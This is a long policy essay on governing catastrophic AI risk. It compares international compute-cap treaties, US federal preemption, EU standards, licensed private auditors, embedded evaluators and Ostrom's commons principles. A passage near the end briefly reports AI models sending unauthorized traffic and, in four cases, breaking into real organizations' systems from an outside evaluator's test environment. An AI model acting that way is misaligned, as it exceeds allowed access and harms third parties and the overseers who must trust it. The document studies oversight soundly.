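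Morrison and colleagues (2019) distinguish three kinds of power. Actors have power by design when they have the formal right to make rules, pragmatic power when they carry out the rules and can do so halfheartedly, and framing power when they can shape how everyone understands the problem. In Europe, legislators required countries to manage their rivers to a common standard. Local officials sympathetic to farmers then used their discretion to weaken the standard, while farming groups presented the law as interference from Brussels. At the Great Barrier Reef, officials close to industry avoided applying the relevant rules, and industry groups, politicians and parts of the media built public support for repealing laws that protected the reef.

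Both systems nominally had many authorities overseeing the same resource. Morrison and colleagues argue that having so many can let powerful actors manipulate a system and can also hide the manipulation, since no one is clearly responsible for the result. The same could happen with AI. A developer's own staff decide how hard to look for a dangerous capability, and the claim that safety rules will let China win can weaken a bill before anyone votes on it.

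A central body would not fix this, because powerful states dominate central bodies too. Having many centers also gives weaker groups more places to press their claims. Under the UN scheme that rewards developing countries for keeping their forests, local elites and foreign carbon traders got around safeguards for indigenous people, but local organizations used the same scheme to win those people more secure land rights. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) studied 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and reports that countries outside the West are building their own AI governance around domestic solutions to shared problems. However, a domestic solution in Kenya or Indonesia gives its government no way to inspect or stop a model in California.

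Kerry and colleagues recognize part of the problem and want poorer countries to have better access to the bodies that write technical standards. The main international committee on AI standards already has members from 59 countries. But sending experts to years of technical meetings costs far more than membership, and the companies can always afford to send theirs.

Morrison and colleagues suggest that the right degree of centralization depends on the problem. Highly decentralized systems may suit familiar problems, such as pollution from a known pipe, where people agree on the solution and have roughly equal power. They think a highly centralized form of polycentric governance may work better for new problems, such as climate change, where people disagree and power is very unequal. They offer this as a question for research. Catastrophic AI risk fits the second description at least as well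 as climate change does.

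## The case for a single lead authority

Two groups want one authority to have the final say over AI, but they agree on little else. One group fears a catastrophe that could begin anywhere, and wants an international body that can inspect AI projects in every country and stop them. That body would be the strictest regulator AI has ever had. The other group wants a single American rulebook in place of fifty sets of state laws, mainly because it would be cheaper and clearer for companies. The version the White House has proposed would mostly remove rules.

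### If the danger can start anywhere

The argument from catastrophe is that a lax regulator's mistakes can harm other countries too. Developers also have some choice about where they work. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares them to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast. If developers can avoid safety tests the same way, everyone's safety depends on the least careful government. The article calls a single global regulator unlikely and proposes that countries recognize each other's safety certificates, but this helps only if the least careful government also certifies to a decent standard.

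In 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed an agency that would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, but only for projects above some level of capability or computing power. Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) went further and offered draft text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much more detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that describes its main concern as catastrophic and extinction risk from AI (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues think nobody, including regulators, knows how to make such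 a system safe. Their proposed authority would therefore forbid the most dangerous work, possibly for decades, instead of licensing it.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. So the plan has to cover the world, but the United States and China would run it as the first members of an executive council, which could admit others later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. The council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly.

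The main rule would limit the number of computing operations a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. A developer would need approval and monitoring to use between 10²² and 10²⁴, and anyone could train freely below that. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the rule would ban new training at a scale companies have already passed. People could keep using existing models.

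To enforce this limit, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would use supply records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers to look for existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them.

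Counting chips isn't enough, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it. They therefore want to ban some AI research too, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They expect the ban to be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and governments could interview them.

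A country that broke the rules, or refused to join and raced ahead, would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" its project, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage or military force. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for any of this doesn't exist yet and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

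### The Baruch Plan

Governments have seriously discussed an authority this powerful before. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives.

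Inspection would be easier if the Authority owned the dangerous plants. If no one else could lawfully run one, any other plant inspectors found would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. Under MIRI's similar rule on chips, a large cluster outside a monitored facility would be a violation regardless of its use.

Baruch also wanted swift punishment that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and setting up enforcement afterwards, and he refused to give up the veto, according to OSTI, a US government archive.

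The Soviet Union later partly softened its position on inspection. Documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But these bodies would sit within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of the year, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

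Better drafting probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had also given up whatever hope it had in the idea.

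The episode still offers supporters of an AI authority some encouragement. Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical schemes can become official policy when a technology seems to threaten human existence, even if some of the support is cynical. MIRI's draft also avoids one problem with Baruch's plan, which would have required the Soviet Union to stop work on its bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Under the draft, both powers would stop large-scale training together, and each could verify the other's compliance independently. But the veto problem remains, because a council whose founding members are the United States and China would find it very hard to punish either of them.

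AI also looks harder to control than atomic energy did, for reasons beyond those Klein and Patrick give. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI development is harder to verify than a nuclear test. They also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate against an attack, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also made the danger of atomic weapons clear by 1946.

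### What could go wrong with a world authority

No existing authority both includes every country and acts quickly. A small council could act quickly, but it would leave nearly all the world's governments under rules made by two of them. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want the UN to lead because every country belongs to it. Yet the UN forum they hope to build on meets for two days a year, has no mandate to negotiate treaties and received no new money from the UN's regular budget.

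It could also set the limit in the wrong place. If 10²⁴ operations is too high, every country is exposed at once. If it's too low, the world may lose decades of benefits from more capable AI. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows where the danger starts, so the limit should be conservative, and the council can raise it later. They would also allow specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Their answer is persuasive if the chance of extinction is anywhere near the 10 percent they discuss, but weaker if the risk is far smaller or if advanced AI would help prevent other disasters.

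Abuse of power, which worries supporters of polycentric governance, is a harder problem because the coalition would track chips, monitor training and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of authoritarianism but think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They propose joint control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. However, they compare the coalition with an almost unregulated race, which doesn't show that a world authority would be safer than several strong national regulators that can check one another. Those regulators would still have to deal with any country that refuses to regulate.

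### One rulebook in place of fifty

The American argument is about preemption, in which a higher level of government displaces lower-level law. In January 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Congress to temporarily suspend certain state AI laws. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) promises "a single, predictable standard" while Congress works out a lasting framework, and treats the growing number of state rules as a threat to national security.

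On 20 March, the White House sent Congress four pages of nonbinding recommendations, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, and decide where data centers go and how their own agencies use AI. But they could not regulate AI development, restrict the use of AI for something that would be legal without it, or penalize developers when other people use their models to break the law.

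The framework also recommends that Congress not create a new federal body to regulate AI. Existing agencies would handle AI in their own fields, with help from industry standards. Congress would have the final say over the rules, but many agencies would apply them and none would lead, so a company would still deal with several regulators under a single set of rules.

There is a reasonable case for a single lead authority. A developer that sells across the country can't easily make a different model for each state, and contradictory rules might force it to leave some markets. The United Nations University article points out that large firms can afford lawyers for dozens of legal systems but small ones often can't, so a patchwork of rules can protect the companies that already dominate.

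The most widely quoted estimate of the cost is much less convincing. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Trevor Wagener calculates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Wagener is chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which published the paper and, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

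Cheaper contracts account for $39 billion of this. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. Wagener takes a 15 percent productivity gain among workers who use AI, a figure from CCIA's own research, and assumes that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 3 percent.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Penn Wharton, a budget-modeling group, estimated that AI would raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035, which Wagener puts at about $660 billion that year. He counts 17.3 percent of each year's gain as federal revenue and adds up that revenue over the decade. But he credits all of AI's estimated effect to preemption, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained. If preemption instead increased AI's contribution by a fifth, matching the rise in adoption he assumes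 for contractors, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion.

Six months earlier, Wagener had estimated total savings of up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), using different forecasts of AI's effects. Neither estimate subtracts the cost of harm that state laws might prevent.

### A uniform rule can be uniformly weak

How well a single rulebook protects people depends on what it contains. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* points out that the White House framework would impose new duties on developers only for child safety, and would not require anyone to evaluate a frontier model before release. It would also displace state laws that make frontier developers report on safety. The framework's term "undue burden" comes from constitutional cases in which courts weigh a law's burden on trade between states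 against its local benefits. The framework doesn't mention benefits, so a useful safety law could be displaced simply because it slows companies down.

The framework's supporters reply that AI development is a federal matter because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy. They also say that existing laws cover many harms. The framework does ask national security agencies to learn to assess frontier models and to plan for their risks with developers, but planning with developers doesn't give the agencies power to stop a model. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, says the proposal suggests that the administration would rather ban states from regulating AI development and have Congress leave it unregulated too.

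National rules don't have to be weak. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) compares the White House framework with a draft bill from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn that includes a formal program for evaluating advanced AI. According to CSET, the bill would also impose a duty of care on developers and displace state laws only where they conflict with its protections.

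Those who want an international authority would have good reason to oppose the White House version. It would take power from the states without giving any federal body the power to stop a model, and it aims for American dominance in AI, whereas Scher and colleagues want the country to give up its lead. Even the stricter FRONTIER Act would fall far short for them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill covers only developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. Supporters of the White House framework don't want a new American regulator, let alone an international one with China on its council.

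## The case for a lead body that works through intermediaries

A government that wants to check a frontier model needs people who understand such models, and most of them work for developers or a handful of testing organizations. The government can set the goal and have others do the checking instead of competing to hire these experts, as governments already do with company accounts, aircraft and medical devices. Supporters want both the common goal that a single lead authority would provide and the knowledge spread among many centers. The approach works only if the lead body can tell when its checkers are doing a bad job.

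### Commanding a checker or persuading one

In *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) distinguish delegation from orchestration. In delegation, a government grants authority to an agent, pays it, monitors its work and can take the authority back. In orchestration, the orchestrator looks for an organization that already wants roughly the same thing and supports it with money, guidance or public endorsement. Making that support conditional gives the orchestrator some influence, but it has no authority over the organization and can't force it to keep cooperating.

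The World Health Organization worked through intermediaries to track disease outbreaks. Some member states wanted to remain the only source of reports about infectious disease, so the WHO enlisted new networks that spread outbreak information over the internet. By the time governments noticed, the networks had proved useful against SARS, and governments approved them. Orchestration is attractive for AI because it can likewise start without a treaty or a new law that opponents could block. The White House accord also uses intermediaries, with the president lending his endorsement while auditors and company boards do the work.

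Delegation tends to fail because the delegate is able to do the job but unwilling, and orchestration because the orchestrator's allies are willing but unable. In the 1980s, many cities hired private companies to run their water supply, and many of the companies skimped on maintenance until the cities took the service back. In postwar Kosovo, foreign donors supported multi-ethnic groups that shared their goal of reconciliation, but these groups had little influence because they refused to take sides. Early modern states had a different problem when they relied on unpaid local notables to collect taxes, because the notables were bad at taxing themselves. Developers that test their own models have a similar conflict of interest.

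The threat to dismiss a delegate works only if someone else can do the job. Governments rarely cancel weapons contracts, even when the weapons are late and over budget, because changing suppliers is costly and embarrassing. They end up persuading contractors they formally command. Abbott and colleagues describe the general tradeoff in a later book, *The governor's dilemma*. Competent agents gain leverage over the government that needs them, but tight control keeps agents from becoming competent. Few organizations outside the developers can evaluate a frontier model well, so a government would find it hard to replace those that can.

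Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) reduced regulation through intermediaries to a regulator, an intermediary and a target. The regulator sets a goal, and the intermediary helps apply it to the target by filling in the rules or by monitoring or enforcing compliance. The intermediary can also tell the regulator which rules don't work. The intermediary gets its authority from the regulator but is often paid by the company it inspects, so it matters which of them can dismiss it.

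### Europe's chain from law to standards

The EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to reduce serious risks but doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. A Code of Practice published in 2025 supplies some of these details. Independent experts drafted it during a consultation that the Commission's AI Office ran with companies, academics and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed early. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses still has to obey the Act and show its compliance some other way, and the Commission can inspect and fine it. The EU therefore combines the kind of support an orchestrator would offer, through the code, with a regulator's power to compel companies.

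The code also calls for independent evaluators to test signatories' riskiest models. It exempts a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, which shows how scarce such evaluators are.

For the longer term, the Act relies on harmonized standards, technical documents written by private European standards bodies at the Commission's request. Under EU law, a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies began work in May 2023 and fell behind schedule. The delay mattered most for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, because companies were due to take on new duties in August 2026 without standards to follow.

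The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law, known as the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moves the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. The duties were delayed partly because the standards were late, but also because several governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules and companies had lobbied for more time. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on frontier models.

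The Commission could have written the technical rules itself, since the Act allows it to issue "common specifications" when the standards bodies don't deliver. But it had turned to those bodies partly because it lacked their technical expertise. If a regulator has nobody else ready to do the work, a slow standards committee can hold up a law.

Even standards that arrive on time may be too vague. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that current AI standards describe procedures. Under the main international standard, a company must adopt an AI policy, set objectives such as fairness, assess impacts and keep records, but the standard doesn't specify how to measure fairness or how much is enough. Canada's rules for soft toys, by contrast, specify how fast a flame may travel across the fabric. Hadfield and Clark also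 see a democratic problem, because standards bodies work by consensus among experts, many of them from large companies, and engineers shouldn't decide among themselves how much danger the public should accept.

China has moved faster, and its standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5 percent of those on a permitted list. The standard can be this precise because the state has already decided what it forbids. No government has a comparable number for an acceptable risk of losing control of an AI system.

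### Licensed private oversight

Hadfield and Clark propose that governments create a market for regulation, an idea that goes back to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators that could show they achieve them. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch. The private regulators would write the detailed requirements, build the testing tools and, with the government's authorization, collect fines. The government would audit their results and could suspend or revoke their licenses. Because they must all achieve the government's outcomes to stay licensed, the private regulators are supposed to compete only on cost and efficiency.

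Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government would require every frontier developer to have a contract, by a set date, with a licensed red-teaming company, which would attack the developer's models to find ways around their safeguards. A group of experts would license companies whose testing justified "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins, and would keep revising the standard for "high confidence".

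The plan would work best where harm is frequent and measurable. A government can compare accident rates among self-driving cars under different private regulators, but it can't wait for an engineered pandemic before judging a regulator's work. It would have to judge the quality of the testing instead, which takes some of the expertise it hoped private regulators would supply, though it would still need fewer experts than an agency that tested every model itself. The small number of frontier developers is another problem. Hadfield and Clark want enough customers to support several competing regulators, but a private regulator with two or three large clients could hardly afford to lose one. Since those clients would be shopping for a low price, the regulator would be tempted to drop the checks whose absence the government was least likely to notice.

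*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on their idea but makes it voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies that set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer could not be sued for harm caused by customers who misuse its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable if a model escaped from the developer's own test environment and attacked someone.

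Ball also addresses the worry that developers would all choose the most lenient auditor. If the commission revokes a private body's license, every company certified by that body loses its legal protection at once. A careful developer would therefore avoid an auditor that also certified careless ones. However, the commission might hesitate to use such a severe penalty. If one body certified most of the industry, revoking its license over one developer's failure would expose all of those companies to lawsuits, and they would fight the decision.

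California has enacted a much milder version. Ball is a fellow at Fathom, the organization that sponsored Senate Bill 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The law firm Pillsbury explained that the bill, as proposed in 2025, would have given certified developers a defense in some lawsuits. A later draft, analyzed by a California State Assembly committee, would have created a commission to write safety standards. The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither provision.

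The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Such an organization may accept payment at market rates from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The developer must not control the organization's conclusions. No developer has to hire one, and in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive.

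A companion law covers auditors more broadly. From January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law without first registering with the agency. Registered auditors may not:

- audit their own work;
- assign someone who held a significant role in the audited work at the company within the past year;
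- let staff seek a job with the company during the audit;
- punish employees who report misconduct.

An audit report has to state what the auditor could not see. It goes to the company, however, and the law doesn't require the auditor to send it to the state or the public. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem. (Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.)

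California will regulate the auditors without making developers use them. Hadfield and Clark would have required developers to hire a private regulator, and Ball would have protected those that did from lawsuits. SB 813 does neither, so demand for audits will have to come from customers, insurers, courts or a later law.

### When companies pay their own inspectors

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to hundreds of thousands of women. To sell them in the EU, it needed approval from a private certifier, which it could choose from any member state. It hired TÜV Rheinland of Germany. The certifier gave notice of its eight visits between 1998 and 2008, and PIP staff hid the evidence. TÜV Rheinland never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. In March 2010, after reports that implants were rupturing,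 inspectors from France's medical regulator went to the factory and uncovered the fraud.

TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine records or test devices, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. A certifier could follow the rules and still miss a crude fraud for a decade. One that checked more thoroughly risked annoying its customer for no extra money. EU law now requires surprise audits.

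Boeing's 737 MAX shows that access alone isn't enough. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification of Boeing's aircraft to about 1,500 Boeing employees, whom Boeing selected and paid and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw. The MAX had new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements didn't know. After two MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the change.

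These employees could see far more than TÜV Rheinland had, but they had careers at Boeing. In a 2016 company survey cited in a House committee's investigation, 39 percent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. The FAA could have taken back any part of the work, but it had to know which part needed its attention. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's judgment but could still act on their own, and China grounded the MAX two days before the FAA did.

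The best-known success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO grades each nuclear plant after a visit by a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's assembled chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know it. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and charges more for plants with poor grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, has its own inspectors at every plant and can shut one down.

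INPO needed that support. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and the owner had promised improvements but hadn't made enough of them. In March 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then criticized the company's management to its board, and the company's chairman and president left in 1988. Joseph Rees tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all.

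In 1980, a typical American reactor shut down automatically several times a year, but by the end of the 1990s it did so less than once a year. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it's hard to say how much, because the NRC had also tightened its rules and utilities lost money whenever a reactor stopped. INPO and the NRC also both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's lid.

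### What embedded evaluators would need

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who checks | Who pays | Who can dismiss the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP implants | EU law | TÜV Rheinland | PIP | PIP; German authorities |
| 737 MAX | FAA | Boeing staff and the FAA | Boeing, for its own staff | Boeing; the FAA |
| INPO | The industry, above the NRC's minimum | INPO staff and peers | All utilities, through dues | Only the utilities together |
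| Regulatory markets | Government | Licensed private regulator | Developer | Developer, by switching; government |
| SB 813 | State criteria and the verifier's methods | Designated organization | Developer, if it chooses | Developer; the state can suspend it |
| Embedded evaluators | Mostly the developer, so far | Outside evaluators | Depends on the contract | Developer, unless a contract or law prevents it |

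Industry paid for the inspections in all three historical cases, so industry funding alone can't explain why INPO did better. A utility that disliked its grade couldn't hire a more lenient inspectorate, and it would have lost its insurance if it left INPO. Many of INPO's inspectors had worked in a good plant and knew how one ran. If a plant's owner ignored them, the insurer could raise the owner's premiums, and the NRC could use its own inspections as grounds to close the plant.

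The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would have good access, including to unreleased models and internal messages that an annual auditor might never see. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have followed up on the unauthorized traffic that the company's engineers noticed in May.

Evaluators who depend on voluntary access would be much less secure than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A company can withdraw that access or give it to friendlier evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues think outside checkers should be neither paid by the developer nor answerable to it, even when they work in its building. Judging by INPO, industry money is tolerable if it comes through a common fund that no single company can cut off. Developers could set up such a fund without waiting for a law.

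The relationship among the utilities would be harder to copy. In the 1980s, most American utilities were regional monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to one another. AI developers compete directly, and a developer that delays a model may lose business to those that don't. They do share some risk. After OpenAI disclosed its incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. This shows that one company's accident can lead another to check its own models more closely, but that is a much smaller step than letting competitors grade its safety.

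Those four cases began in a test environment run by an outside evaluator. Evaluators can therefore cause accidents as well as catch them, and one that runs a developer's tests shouldn't also judge whether the tests were safe. AB 1405's ban on auditors reviewing their own work would be a sensible rule for embedded evaluators too. But the rule would require more evaluators in a field that already has few, and those evaluators may share the same blind spots.

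An evaluator who objects to a major release could lose both access and future clients. Abbott and colleagues warn that orchestration tends to fail when intermediaries would have to risk heavy losses. The mercenary captains of Renaissance Italy, for example, often avoided the dangerous battles their employers wanted them to fight. A legal duty to report serious objections to a regulator would take some pressure off the evaluator, who could tell the developer that the law required the report. The report would also have to reach someone with the power to act on it. In the EU that could be the Commission, but the American testing agencies have no clear authority to stop a release.

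## Do the rules that protect commons fit catastrophic AI risk?

The eight design principles in Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) cover questions such as who pays the guards that villagers hire for a shared forest, and who can dismiss them. AI developers would face the same questions with embedded evaluators, and researchers have since applied the principles to AI. But the principles come from studies of shared fisheries, water and forests, so how much they help against catastrophic AI risk depends partly on what the shared resource would be.

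### What would the commons be?

A fish stock is a common-pool resource, like the California groundwater, because each catch leaves less for everyone else. It is just as hard to keep people from using a public good, but one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. In *Governing the invisible commons*, Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (2014) class the protection that the ozone layer provides as a public good.

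Work on "AI commons" usually concerns resources that people want to share. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the resource is a pool of data, model weights or computing power that a trust or cooperative could run. *Prompt Commons* (2025) applies Ostrom's principles to a shared collection of prompts for AI systems that cities use, in which neighborhood groups contribute to a citywide layer. These projects may be worthwhile, but they provide little evidence about how to prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

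For catastrophic risk, the obvious candidate for a commons is shared exposure, which nobody can opt out of. But one person's exposure doesn't use up anyone else's, so safety from catastrophe is a public good, like ozone protection. Epstein and colleagues argue that commons theory can still help in such cases because the incentives are much the same. A company that made ozone-destroying chemicals kept the profit and shared the damage with the whole world, as a fisherman keeps his catch and shares the loss of the stock. An AI developer that skips a safety test is in a similar position. But unlike a fisherman, who doesn't think he can save the stock by catching more, a developer may sincerely believe that everyone will be safer if it builds the most powerful model before a careless rival does.

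Public trust comes closer to the definition of a commons. One company's scandal leaves less trust for the rest, and it's hard to stop a careless company from benefiting from the industry's reputation. American nuclear utilities were protecting something like this when they graded each other's plants. But trust falls only when the public hears about a failure, so companies can also protect it by keeping failures secret.

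The closest match for a fishery may be the time AI developers can spend on testing without falling behind their rivals. When one company cuts its testing by a month, the others have less time to test too. A handful of companies share this time, all of them benefit if some of it remains, and it recovers if they slow down together. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats Ostrom's principles as ways to limit destructive competition within a group, which suits this case well. Even with plenty of time, though, developers could use it badly.

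Who counts as a user depends on how the commons is defined. If the commons is time for testing, the users are a few companies. If it is exposure to catastrophe, the users could be either the developers who create the risk or the eight billion people who bear it. In the places Ostrom studied, the people who could ruin a resource were mostly the people who depended on it.

### Eight principles and 77 cases

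In plain words, Ostrom's principles are:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users get out is in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offense.
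6. Users can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments let the users make their own rules.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, users organize its governance in nested layers.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested Ostrom's design principles against 91 studies published after her book. It scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. The sharpest criticism came from nine purely theoretical works, which averaged 2.33, rather than from fieldwork.

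They then examined 77 cases of communities managing a resource. For each case, they recorded whether long-term management had succeeded and whether each principle was present, leaving a blank where information in the original study was missing or ambiguous. A case supported a principle if the community had followed it and succeeded, or had not followed it and failed. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as contrary ones.

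The strongest result was for monitors who answer to the users, with 35 cases in favor and 3 against. In one forest in Nepal, for example, every member household helped pay two guards, and the villagers supervised them. In another Nepali forest, local authorities paid the guards and the villagers did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people were starting to take too much from the second forest.

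The principle of nested layers had the weakest support, with 34 cases in favor and 17 against, and was the only one whose support was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. That is a problem for supporters of polycentric governance, because *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* calls nested layers "the principle of polycentricity".

The review has weaknesses. All three researchers worked at Indiana University, as Ostrom did, and she commented on the manuscript. They relied on the original authors' judgments of each case, and a second person didn't always check the coding. Correlations can also mislead, because poor results may lead people to adopt a rule. One study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was already in trouble. An AI company that invites more evaluators after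 an accident could look bad for the same reason.

Cox and colleagues kept five principles and divided each of the other three in two. They separated the boundaries of the group from those of the resource, rules that suit local conditions from rules that share costs and benefits fairly, and monitoring the users from monitoring the resource. The last distinction is useful for AI because inspectors might know which companies are training large models without knowing how dangerous those models are.

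### Applying the principles to frontier AI

The verdicts below take exposure to catastrophe as the commons and developers as its users.

| Principle | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Fits in part | Few companies train frontier models, and they need many traceable chips. But a stolen or published model can spread anywhere, and so can the harm. |
| Suitable rules and fair shares | Fits poorly | Limits on computing power go out of date as training methods improve. Developers keep the profits, while outsiders would bear most of the harm. |
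| Participation in rule-making | Fits only through representatives | The people at risk are everyone. |
| Accountable monitors | Fits well for hardware, less well for models | Inspectors can count chips. Evaluators depend on the developer for access and may not know which dangers to look for. |
| Graduated sanctions | Fits small breaches only | A regulator can answer a late report with a warning and then a fine. It can't do that with a catastrophe. |
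| Quick, cheap conflict resolution | Important but mostly missing | Courts are slow, and no tribunal could settle a dispute between the United States and China over a dangerous model. |
| Freedom to make their own rules | Fits badly | Companies could write rules that pass the danger on to others. |
| Nested layers | Fits, without a top layer | Companies, states, national governments and the EU all have some authority, but no international body can stop a model. |

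The farmers on an irrigation canal can all come to a meeting, but the people who might die in an AI catastrophe are too numerous to do so, and legislatures, courts and consultations have to represent them. That representation can exist in name only. Cox and colleagues describe a village in Tanzania where residents belonged to the assembly that was supposed to manage the grazing land, but the assembly was ineffective. A public consultation on AI would work no better if developers could ignore it.

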